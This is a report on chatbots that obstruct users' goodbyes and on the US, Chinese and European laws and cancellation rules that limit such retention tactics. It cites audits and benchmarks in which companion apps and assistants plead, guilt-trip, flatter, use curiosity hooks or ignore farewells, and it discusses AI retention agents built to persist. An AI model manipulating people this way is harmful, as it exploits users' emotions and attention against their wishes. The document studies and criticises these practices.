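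These figures cover 13 kinds of harm, from hate speech to control and manipulation, and the simulated user was trying to provoke them, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot will resist a goodbye. The differences between models are more informative. At seven exchanges, the unsafe rate ranged from 5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 58 percent for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. All ten models were given the same characters, so most of that gap must come from the models themselves. An operator that picks a cheap model may therefore also be affecting how safely its companions behave.

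### What companies intended

De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they later acknowledge that they don't know how the replies arise or whether the designers are aware of them. The companies have a motive, since all five apps with manipulative replies sold premium features and three also showed advertisements. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no add-ons, is evidence that a companion app can avoid such replies. But it is only one app, with a different purpose, and the absence of manipulative replies there doesn't prove that the other five companies planned theirs.

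In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) accept that a manipulative reply may come from the model rather than from a designer's intent to deceive. But they argue that platforms differ so much that design choices must often contribute to such replies.

Intent is easier to infer from buttons and menus, which people usually write or at least approve. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, recorded 171 instances of the apps presenting characters as human. Of these, 67 were in the interface, 84 in text from the model and 20 unclear. An app called Cute AI begs departing users to stay and then offers them two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. The wording of the second choice was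 probably deliberate.

No public document appears to show a company ordering its chatbots to manipulate people who are leaving. The leaked Meta guidelines of 2025 named retention as a purpose, but they concerned follow-up messages, not replies to a goodbye. Still, companies can't plausibly claim for long that they don't know how their chatbots respond to goodbyes, because any operator could repeat the audit on its own product with 200 scripted goodbyes in very little time and for very little money.

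### General-purpose assistants

Like companion apps, general-purpose chatbots can be hard to leave. Six of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had used one, such as ChatGPT or Claude, as their romantic partner. When one ChatGPT user said he was tired of studying, the chatbot replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

Most people use assistants for more ordinary tasks, where the pressure to continue tends to come before the user says goodbye. Joshi and colleagues include this pressure in a taxonomy of 37 dark patterns. They collected patterns that researchers had documented in websites, games and other technology, and kept those that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups, covering data collection, misleading information, loss of autonomy, false emotional connection and pressure to spend money. The taxonomy gives examples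 but no frequencies, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of the problem.

One of the taxonomy's examples is ChatGPT ending an answer with a teaser, such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". It treats this as the chatbot version of infinite scrolling on social media. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of how users perceive such patterns, uses the term "interaction padding" for wordy answers and excessive follow-up questions.

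A teaser comes when the user has given no sign of leaving, so it is not exit resistance, and a law that applies only to goodbyes would not cover it. Many follow-up offers are welcome. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, may be glad to be offered a shopping list. A teaser is harder to defend when the assistant could have put the information in its answer.

Joshi and colleagues also criticise a pop-up that ChatGPT shows during long sessions to suggest a break. It has a large black button marked "Keep chatting", while the other option is small plain text reading "This was helpful". This design makes continuing the more obvious choice and doesn't make clear that the other option is a way to stop.

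Researchers have also begun to test assistants systematically. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, including user retention. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Huang and colleagues tested 26 more recent models, including several released in September 2026. They took opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT, rewrote some of them, and checked each model's reply against nine rules. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", defined as any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8 percent of checks, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 67.3 percent for Grok-3, from 19 months earlier. The latest Claude Opus model broke them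 in about 29 percent of checks, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed around 60 percent.

The improvement in Grok suggests that a developer can reduce such behaviour quickly. The rates do not show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers selected messages that had already led older models to break a rule. The rates also combine all nine rules, so a model could do well overall and still end every answer with a teaser. The most common failures included flattery and not telling a confused user that the chatbot was an AI.

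The main test scored only the reply to a user's first message, which is rarely a goodbye. In a smaller set of longer conversations, models broke the rules more often. Neither benchmark measures how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini responds when a user tries to leave, and nobody seems to have published an audit of assistants comparable to the one of companion apps.

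## Laws against obstructing the end of a conversation

In March 2026, Washington and Oregon enacted the first US laws restricting what a companion chatbot may say to a user who is trying to leave. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and these restrictions protect only minors. China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, also protect adults. Compliance with them depends more on whether a chatbot keeps talking after a user asks to leave than on what it says.

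### Washington and Oregon

Washington's governor signed the state's law on 24 March, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The law, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor.

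The act lists eight such techniques. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment after the user indicates a wish to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete their account. Two others are prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship, and making statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to come back often. The rest include praising the user excessively, imitating a romance and encouraging minors to keep things from their parents.

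The ban on prompts to return also covers some unprompted contact. An AI companion's message telling a 15-year-old that it misses her would be covered, even if she had never said goodbye. An offer to finish yesterday's recipe probably would not be, because it has nothing to do with emotional support.

Oregon's law, *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), applies to the same three exit signals. After any of them, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" and other attempts to make the user feel guilt or sympathy.

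Washington bars the chatbot from simulating feelings of guilt, which read literally means its own guilt, as in "I must have bored you, I'm so sorry". Oregon instead bars attempts to make the user feel guilty, which is what companion chatbots usually do when they plead with people. But Oregon's clause covers only unsolicited messages, so it arguably doesn't apply to the chatbot's reply when a teenager asks "Will you miss me?"

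### California's reminders

The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, takes a different approach. It requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The act doesn't restrict what the chatbot says when those users try to leave.

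The three-hour reminder does little to stop chatbots from obstructing farewells. Participants in the main farewell experiment chatted for 15 minutes, so they would never have seen it. Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI also has limits, since the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide already knew it wasn't a person.

According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", whatever the user's age. That would have covered nearly every tactic for keeping people in a conversation, along with some harmless behaviour, such as a companion encouraging its user to practise Spanish every day. The legislature removed the provision before passing the bill.

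California added a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. The time limits at least cap how long a chatbot can keep a minor talking, whatever tactics it uses.

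SB 1119 may also affect adults, because operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

### Other state laws of 2026

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Most of these laws focus on disclosure and suicide prevention. The laws also commonly protect minors from emotional manipulation or addictive design, though the details vary by state (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

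Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated on 23 June, classes Washington's law as protecting minors from manipulative features and Georgia's as protecting them from some of these features. It classes most of the other laws, including those of Colorado, Iowa and Nebraska, as protecting minors only from "extreme harms". It also puts Oregon's law in that group, even though the law has a clause on goodbyes, so the labels are only a rough guide to how each law deals with ending a conversation.

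According to the tracker, Tennessee made it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. This targets training, when a model can learn to plead with users to stay even if no one scripts the pleas. The tracker also lists a bill to limit emotional dependence among users of all ages, which Virginia's Senate passed but the legislature held over until 2027.

### China's duty to stop

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued their Interim Measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures require providers to offer convenient ways to leave, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a typed keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly stop the service and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

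Like the five-second rule for robocalls, this duty doesn't depend on the content of the message. A regulator only has to decide whether the user asked to leave and the chatbot carried on, not whether a reply simulated loneliness or aroused guilt. The Measures separately forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence or from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

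The fines are small. For most violations, the authorities can issue a warning, order the provider to fix the problem and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop offering the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

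China's largest AI companies nevertheless reacted quickly. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) reports that Tencent shut down Yuanbao's user-built personas on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that Doubao and Qwen would do the same around the 15 July deadline. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million. A $30,000 fine would not deter companies of that size, but an order to stop offering a service might.

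Some users who had spent years training personas to talk like a dead relative or partner got about ten days' notice. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, and smaller companion apps kept running.

The shutdowns are weak evidence about the exit duty in particular. The Measures also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require a safety assessment before launch and again at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Any of these rules could have persuaded a company to drop its personas. The shutdowns also don't show how Maoxiang responds when a user says goodbye, which a small audit could establish.

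### Who is protected, and from which products

The Washington and Oregon clauses on goodbyes don't protect adults. This fits the evidence poorly, because the participants in the farewell experiments and in Chen and Hiniker's interviews were all adults. Legislators had good reasons to start with children, who may be easier to pressure, but nobody has shown that adults can easily ignore these tactics.

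The states also differ on when an operator must treat a user as a minor. Under California's SB 243, the operator must know that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. Washington's act covers that case and also chatbots "directed to minors", a phrase it doesn't define. Oregon's duties begin when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) considers this the broadest of the three standards, since it probably obliges companies to act on hints, such as a user repeatedly mentioning ninth-grade homework.

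Oregon's definition of a companion is the narrowest. The system must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It must do all three, so a romance app that only responded to its user would probably fall outside the law.

Coverage in Washington and California instead depends on what a system can do, including whether it can sustain a relationship across several conversations. Gluck notes that this may include general-purpose assistants. All three states exempt customer-service bots, business tools and video-game characters that stay on the topic of the game, but Washington withdraws the exemption from a business tool that sustains a relationship and tends to provoke emotional responses. China excludes customer service, work assistants and educational services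 if they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. Its Measures don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to companies operating from abroad.

Individuals can sue in all three states. In Oregon and California, a person injured by a violation can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. If each unlawful reply counts as a violation, 31 of them would cost an operator in Oregon more than the largest fine under China's Measures. Washington makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general can enforce. Individuals can sue under that act only for injury to their business or property, so a teenager who stayed up talking to a chatbot because it begged her not to leave would probably have no claim unless she also lost money. In China, government agencies enforce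 the Measures.

### The six tactics

The table shows how these laws apply to the six farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. The US columns apply only if the user is a minor and the law covers the product. The China column applies only if an ordinary goodbye counts as a request to leave. This is likely but not certain, since the Measures give buttons, voice commands and keywords as examples.

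| Tactic | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | California SB 243 | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | Possibly, as discouraging a break | Possibly, as arousing guilt | No | Probably |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional pressure to respond ("Why? Are you going somewhere?") | Possibly, as discouraging a break | Possibly, as arousing guilt | No | Yes |
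| Fear of missing out (the curiosity hook) | Possibly, as discouraging a break | Probably not, unless it misrepresents the chatbot | No | Yes |
| Coercive restraint ("No, you're not going") | Probably, as discouraging a break | Unclear, unless it also pleads | No | Yes |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Probably not | No | No | Yes |

Emotional neglect, which accounted for only about a fifth of the tactics in the audit, is the only one that Washington and Oregon both clearly cover. The legislators seem to have had begging chatbots in mind. Their clauses are about distress, loneliness and abandonment, and a chatbot that changes the subject expresses none of these.

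No US law in the table clearly covers the curiosity hook, which kept people talking longest in the experiments. A message like "Before you go, there's one more thing" contains no simulated distress or request for sympathy. In Washington, a lawyer could argue that it is a statement designed to discourage a break. The operator could answer that nobody designed it, because the model produced it on its own, and that a moment's curiosity doesn't prolong an emotional relationship. The argument that nobody designed it would be weaker once the operator had seen such replies in its own logs and done nothing about them.

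Two other Oregon provisions might apply. The first bars reward systems intended to maximise the time a minor spends with the companion, but a single teaser is unlikely to count as one. The second bars material misrepresentations about the companion's identity or capabilities. That could cover a chatbot's offer to show a selfie it took today, since it has no body to photograph, but not an offer merely to tell the user something else.

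### A goodbye that may signal suicide

Suppose a 16-year-old who has been telling a companion chatbot that life feels hopeless writes, "Goodbye. Thank you for everything." The chatbot should not treat this as an ordinary sign-off, and the laws don't require it to. Washington and Oregon both require operators to detect when users of any age express suicidal intent and to refer them to a crisis line. The referral may delay the user's exit, but it doesn't involve simulating feelings.

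A chatbot that adds "It would break my heart to lose you" does what both states prohibit. "Your sister would be devastated" is a harder case. Read literally, it is an attempt to arouse guilt, which Oregon bars after a user says goodbye. But Oregon also requires operators to use clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal intent after a referral, and clinicians do ask suicidal patients about their reasons for living. A court would probably put the crisis duty first, although the act has no rule on which provision takes priority.

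In China, a provider must end the conversation when the user asks to leave, but if it detects a threat to life, it must also intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. It can meet both duties by showing a crisis number once, ending the conversation, and contacting that person separately.

Operators could abuse the exception for crisis messages by asking every departing user whether they're all right, which would hold people back just as a plea to stay does. A crisis message should therefore depend on what the user has said, not on the goodbye alone. Washington and Oregon require operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, so an implausibly high number could be evidence that an operator used referrals to retain people.

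### A warning about unsaved work

A user who has spent an hour writing a story with a chatbot says goodbye, and the chatbot replies that the draft isn't saved. Neither Washington's nor Oregon's clause applies, because the warning contains no distress, guilt or appeal to a relationship. A regulator who read China's rule literally could find a violation, since the chatbot sent another message after the user asked to leave. But a single notice that the user can ignore is hard to call an obstruction, and a work assistant would normally fall outside the Measures.

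The warning about an unsaved draft and the curiosity hook both tell the user about something they will miss by leaving, but the draft already exists and belongs to the user, while the chatbot invents the "one more thing" as the user leaves. An operator can also avoid the need for a warning by saving drafts automatically.

Companion apps could exploit the resemblance with a message such as "If you leave now, I'll forget everything you told me," which is both a warning about lost data and a plea to stay. If the message is false, Oregon's ban on misrepresenting a companion's capabilities would cover it when the user is a minor. If it is true because the company charges for memory, the chatbot could give the same information without the first-person appeal to sympathy, for example by stating that the app will delete the conversation and offering a button to save it.

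### A work assistant that suggests another task

An office worker tells an AI assistant, "That's all for today", and it offers to draft tomorrow's agenda. She declines, and it offers to tidy her inbox. This is exit resistance, but none of these laws is likely to cover it, because she is an adult, the product is a business tool and the offers aren't emotional.

That seems reasonable for a tool that an employer has chosen, because the employer pays for the wasted time and can change the settings or buy something else. It seems less reasonable for a general-purpose assistant that a teenager uses both for homework and as a confidant. Washington's law may treat that assistant as a companion, but even then, offering her another practice quiz after she has said she is finished would be a violation only if it helped to prolong an emotional relationship.

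China's rule would cover this behaviour if it applied to the assistant, because another offer, emotional or not, continues the interaction. Just Security points out that the boundary between a tool and a companion is unclear in such cases, because a writing assistant can become a confidant without anyone redesigning it.

### Whether the terms are too vague

Companies object that some terms in these laws are too vague to comply with. When California was considering SB 243, the industry group TechNet and other trade associations asked what it meant for a chatbot to "meet a user's social needs", and whether a mock job interview would count. The legislature kept the phrase. The groups also worried that private lawsuits would punish trivial failures, such as a glitch that delayed a reminder due every three hours.

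Gluck raises similar problems with the newer laws. Washington's ban on discouraging breaks could cover many ordinary ways of holding a user's attention, and the act doesn't authorise any agency to write rules clarifying when a product is directed to minors. "Excessive praise" is also hard to define. The uncertainty is worse for chatbot operators, because they can't read each reply before the user does and may owe $1,000 for each one that a court finds unlawful.

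This objection is much weaker for goodbyes than for praise or companionship in general. The clauses on leaving apply only after an event that an operator can usually identify, and there is always a reply that complies. A chatbot that answers "Goodbye, take care" breaks none of these laws, however a court eventually interprets guilt or sympathy. The exception is a possible suicide risk, where the law calls for a referral. An operator unsure whether its product counts as a companion can easily have it give the same reply.

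Washington and Oregon also require only reasonable measures, so a company does not have to prevent every bad reply. A company that tested its chatbot with a few hundred farewells, fixed the problems it found and repeated the test after each model update would have a good defence if the chatbot still made one plea for a user to stay. The audit's two judges rarely disagreed, so people can probably recognise these replies consistently, although the judges applied their own criteria and not those in the statutes.

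Vagueness about which products a law covers is a bigger problem. An operator can't resolve it by changing one reply, because a covered product may also need age checks, safety assessments and a ban on romance for minors. Just Security calls the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" in China's Measures murky and says the rule leaves much of the judgment to providers. The operators of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao resolved the doubt by removing personas altogether, so adults who had broken no rule lost companions they wanted to keep.

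A state could therefore make its law clearer and broader with a rule on goodbyes that is separate from its rules on companion chatbots. The rule might allow a chatbot one reply to a goodbye, in which it could not ask a question or offer a reason to stay, with exceptions for crisis referrals and notices about the user's own data. It would cover the curiosity hook without requiring anyone to identify an emotion. Because operators could comply easily, the rule could also cover conversations with adults and general-purpose assistants, and no one would have to decide which assistants are companions.

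## Cancelling a subscription and the limits on retention offers

A user who says goodbye to a companion chatbot keeps paying for any premium plan until she cancels it. Cancellation rules are older than the new laws on farewells and cover far more products, from gyms to meal kits. They mainly limit how much a seller may delay or obstruct a customer who asks to cancel.

### Why inattention pays

Automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid plans are negative options, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement, according to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). They save people from having to re-order a product they still want, such as electricity, every month. But they also bring in money from people who no longer want the product and haven't noticed the charge.

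A subscriber who has stopped using a $15-a-month service and has a one-in-six chance of noticing each monthly charge will pay for six unwanted months on average, or $90. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney measured the effect of such inattention using records from a payment card network. When a bank replaces a card, a subscription charged to the old one may lapse unless the customer updates her details, so she has to think about whether she wants it. Across ten popular services, cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenues by 14 percent to more than 200 percent, depending on the service. Some people may have let a subscription lapse to avoid the nuisance of entering a new card number, but the jump is hard to explain without a good deal of inattention.

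Making cancellation difficult is also more profitable when customers are inattentive. A customer who gives up halfway through may not think about the subscription again for months, so a few extra screens can earn the seller months of extra payments.

### The federal rule that never fully took effect

The FTC's original Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans like book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines. By 2024, FTC staff estimated that just 25 sellers were subject to it. In 2014, the agency decided against expanding the rule, partly because it hoped that ROSCA, the 2010 statute on online subscriptions, would be enough.

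The FTC changed its position after years of further complaints. Its *Negative Option Rule* (2024) extended the rule to every kind of negative option in every medium. Sellers could not misrepresent any material fact. They had to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get express consent, and provide a simple way to cancel, which gave the rule its nickname, "click-to-cancel". Cancelling had to be at least as easy as joining and available through the same medium. In an example from BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026), a company that signed people up with one button in an app had to let them cancel with one button in the app.

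FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak predicted in her *Dissenting Statement re Negative Option Rule* that the rule would probably not survive a legal challenge. On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply in full, the Eighth Circuit struck it down because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives when it proposed the rule. The FTC must do this for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and the court held that an analysis published with the final rule came too late. BCLP reports that the court also found the FTC had exceeded its authority, but neither the agency nor the law firm that won the case mentions such a finding. The decision brought back the 1973 rule.

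The FTC did not appeal. In March 2026 it started again by publishing a notice in which it asked the public whether it needs a new rule and what the rule should contain. It reported that complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Growth in subscriptions could partly explain the increase, so it doesn't show that sellers have become worse. The FTC used much of the notice to request numbers, including how long people take to join and to cancel, which should help it write the analysis it skipped last time.

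Comments closed on 13 April. No new federal rule was in force by July, according to Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026), and the FTC does not appear to have proposed one since. The previous attempt took about five years from the first notice to the final rule, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*.

### Amazon Prime and the meaning of "simple"

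Without the rule, the FTC still relies on ROSCA, which requires "simple mechanisms" for cancelling but doesn't define "simple". The agency's largest case under ROSCA concerned Amazon's Prime membership.

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and then made it hard to leave. People could join with a click or two. To cancel online, they had to find a process that Amazon's staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the lawsuit.

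On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. A jury trial on the remaining issues, including cancellation, began the following week. Amazon settled within days for $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and to refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each.

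The settlement also requires Amazon to show a clear button for declining Prime and to let members cancel by the method they used to join. Two months earlier, the Eighth Circuit had struck down a general rule that imposed much the same test. But the settlement binds only Amazon, and because the jury never reached a verdict, the case did not decide whether a cancellation process with four pages and six clicks can be "simple".

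The FTC has sued Uber, alleging that cancelling its subscription could take as many as 32 actions. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) describes a $7.5 million settlement over allegedly hidden cancellation options. The firm represented the businesses that defeated the FTC's negative option rule, but it still tells companies to expect close scrutiny of how customers cancel.

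### State and city rules

About 30 states have their own versions of the click-to-cancel rule, according to Skadden's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). California's is among the strictest. It requires businesses to let people who subscribed online cancel online, without extra steps that obstruct or delay cancellation.

New York City adopted the first municipal rule, which has been in force since 1 October 2026. The *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires businesses to make cancelling as easy as joining and to accept cancellations through every medium in which they accept sign-ups. Someone who joined in person must also be able to cancel online. The rule exempts banks and some other businesses.

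Fines start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation. The refund provision may matter more. A business that breaks the rule owes the customer everything it charged after her first attempt to cancel. If she tried in January, gave up and succeeded in July, the business has to return the charges in between, which are what it gained by obstructing her. The January attempt is hard to prove, since a customer who hung up after 20 minutes on hold may have no record of why she called. A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, which she can use if the business has to keep it and hand it over.

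### Europe's button and Britain's new regime

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required a withdrawal button for contracts that consumers make online. The button must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period, usually 14 days. The customer gives their name and identifies the contract, then presses a second button to confirm. Neither step includes a retention offer, and the customer receives an acknowledgement after confirming.

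The withdrawal button helps only people who change their minds soon after buying. Someone who loses interest in the eighth month can no longer withdraw and has to cancel under the contract or national law. Germany has required a separate cancellation button for most online subscriptions since July 2022.

The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 addresses customers' inattention more directly. Sellers must send reminders before renewals, and customers get a new 14-day cooling-off period when a free trial becomes a paid plan or a contract renews for a year or more. Customers must also be able to cancel without taking steps that aren't reasonably necessary. The government first planned to start the regime in spring 2026, then postponed it to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

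The British test looks strict on compulsory retention offers, because a customer doesn't need to listen to a sales pitch to end a contract. An offer on the same page as a working cancel button is easier to defend, because the customer can ignore it.

### Limits on retention offers

A retention offer can be good for the customer. Someone leaving because of the price may be glad to pay half as much, and someone going abroad for three months may prefer to pause. But each offer takes time, and a long enough series of them is an obstacle to cancelling. The FTC and the states have considered several ways of separating helpful offers from obstructive ones.

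In 2023, the FTC proposed requiring sellers to get a customer's consent before presenting a "save", the industry's term for a retention offer, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Proposes to Rewrite Negative Option Rule*. A seller could ask whether the customer wanted to hear an offer, but would have to cancel if the customer said no. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested a stricter "one-time 'no' rule", which the FTC summarised in its proposal. It would require a seller to accept the first request to cancel and end the transaction without pitching anything.

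The FTC dropped its limit on retention offers, or "saves", from the 2024 rule after receiving comments on both sides, and said it would seek further comment. One weakness of the limit was its definition of a save, which included any additional offer, any reason to keep the existing one and "similar information". A seller might therefore have needed a customer's consent before warning her that cancelling would delete her photos. The final rule did not restrict saves as such. According to Kelley Drye, sellers could make them as long as the saves didn't undermine the simple way to cancel.

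California allows businesses to make retention offers as long as customers can still cancel while the offer is being made. A website may show a discount or explain the effects of cancelling only if it displays a prominent "click to cancel" button or link at the same time. On the phone, the business must first tell customers that they can finish cancelling at any time by saying so. Once a customer clicks the button or asks to cancel, the business must process the cancellation promptly.

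New York State is more permissive. The text Cobalt Law quotes lets a business respond to a cancellation request with a discount or other benefit, as long as it doesn't "obstruct or unreasonably delay" the cancellation. New York City's rule is worded differently, but the department says it means the same thing.

| Approach | What the seller may do after a request to cancel | When it must cancel |
|---|---|---|
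| Hoofnagle's proposal | Make no offer | At the first request |
| FTC proposal of 2023 (dropped) | Ask whether the customer wants to hear an offer | When she declines to hear it |
| California | Make offers while keeping the way to cancel open | When she clicks the button or repeats the request |
| New York State and City | Make offers | Before the offers cause unreasonable delay |

In its 2026 notice, the FTC reopens the question of whether it is unfair to make an offer "instead of promptly honoring a consumer's request to cancel". After more than a decade of reviewing its rule, the agency is still asking for basic facts: how many people accept these offers, how much they save, and how much longer cancelling takes for those who refuse.

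### A retention agent that doesn't tire

A call centre pays for every minute its staff spend arguing with a caller who wants to cancel. If keeping a subscriber is worth $90 and a human agent costs 75 cents a minute, another minute pays for itself only if it persuades at least one more caller in 120 to stay. If an AI agent costs one cent a minute, one in 9,000 is enough. This calculation leaves out customers who get annoyed and tell their friends, but it suggests that a company using AI would have a reason to continue well past the point where a human agent would give up.

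An AI agent can also tailor each appeal. If it can see a customer's viewing history, it might mention that she is three episodes from the end of a series. It might offer 10 percent off, then 20, and learn from thousands of conversations which customers hold out for 50. A human agent can do some of this, but usually has to follow a script while other callers wait.

The same technology could make cancelling much easier. An AI agent can answer at any hour and process a cancellation in seconds, which would eliminate the long hold times that the FTC complained of in 2023. Whether it does depends on what the company has told the agent to do, or has trained it to do by rewarding it for retaining customers.

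New York's standard is the weakest of the four against a persistent AI. "Unreasonable delay" is easy to recognise when a caller has waited for an hour, but an AI agent can make six short, harmless-looking appeals in two minutes. A regulator would have to decide how many appeals amount to unreasonable delay. California's approach avoids this judgment because the customer can stop the agent at any time.

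People do not always leave when they are free to, though. The curiosity hook worked in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues even though participants could close the chat at any time, so a cancel button beside the chat would presumably not have made much difference. Asking for consent first would help more, because a customer who declined would never see the appeal. But the request for consent can become a hook too, as in "Before you cancel, can I tell you something about your account?" A rule could prevent this by requiring the seller to state the actual offer in the request, such as "You can stay for $9 a month, or cancel now."

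Language models can also produce fluent but false statements. New York City's list of unlawful obstacles includes misrepresenting the consequences of cancellation, and its wording doesn't require intent. A company could therefore break the rule if its agent invents a $50 exit fee, even if no one at the company mentioned such a fee.

### What symmetry would demand of a chatbot

The FTC's 2024 rule dealt with chatbots directly. According to The TMCA's *FTC Finalizes Click to Cancel and Negative Option Rule*, an online seller could not require a customer to "interact with a live or virtual representative" to cancel if she had not needed one to join. That text is no longer in force, but New York City's requirement that cancelling be as easy as joining should also mean that a person who subscribed by clicking a button doesn't have to talk to a bot to cancel.

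The test is harder to apply when the chatbot made the sale. For example, a companion app's chatbot might suggest a premium plan, and a user might subscribe by replying "yes" and tapping a payment button. A symmetrical exit would let her write "cancel my plan" and tap one button to confirm. If the chatbot said it would miss her, asked why she was leaving, and offered a free week before showing the button, leaving would take more steps than joining. The chatbot could not justify the extra steps by pointing to the ten minutes it had spent talking her into the plan, because the fair comparison is between someone who has already decided to join and someone who has already decided to leave.

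An operator could test this by having software play both kinds of customer a few hundred times and comparing how many messages and how much time each needs. Averages alone could hide a problem, because the typical cancellation time will look fine if most customers can cancel in ten seconds, even if one in five gets stuck in a loop of "Sorry, I didn't understand that". In its notice, the FTC asks for cancellation times at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which would reveal some of these problems but not one that affects only the slowest fifth of customers. A chatbot test should therefore also report times for the slowest tenth.

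The symmetry requirement also has a loophole, because a seller can satisfy it by making sign-up harder. Few sellers would want to lose buyers that way, but a company that already enrols people through a long chat could claim the right to make them cancel through an equally long one. ROSCA still requires a *simple* cancellation mechanism, however complicated the sign-up was.

### When the customer sends an agent

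Customers can also use AI agents to cancel subscriptions. A personal agent with access to a card statement could spot an unused subscription, ask its user whether she still wants it, and cancel it if she doesn't. It would keep track of the charge and stay on hold for as long as necessary. If such agents became common, they would reduce the revenue that sellers earn from customers' inattention, which would give sellers more reason to obstruct them.

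The best evidence on how agents would cope with dark patterns comes from *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine types by inserting deceptive elements into the live pages of 55 websites. The study gave 29 people and five agents ordinary tasks, such as ordering a pizza or adding a jacket to a basket. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5 percent of the time, and the agents avoided them between 62.4 and 68.3 percent of the time. The overall difference between people and agents was not statistically significant.

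Agents and people also tended to fall for the same tactics. Averaged across both, they avoided 90 percent of attempts to shame them into accepting, such as a decline button that makes the user sound indifferent to the news. They avoided only 45 percent of trick wording, such as a choice between "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification", and 29 percent of preselected options. They avoided hidden information least often, at 11 percent, but the test counted a failure whenever someone didn't click to reveal an extra fee, even if they may not have cared about it.

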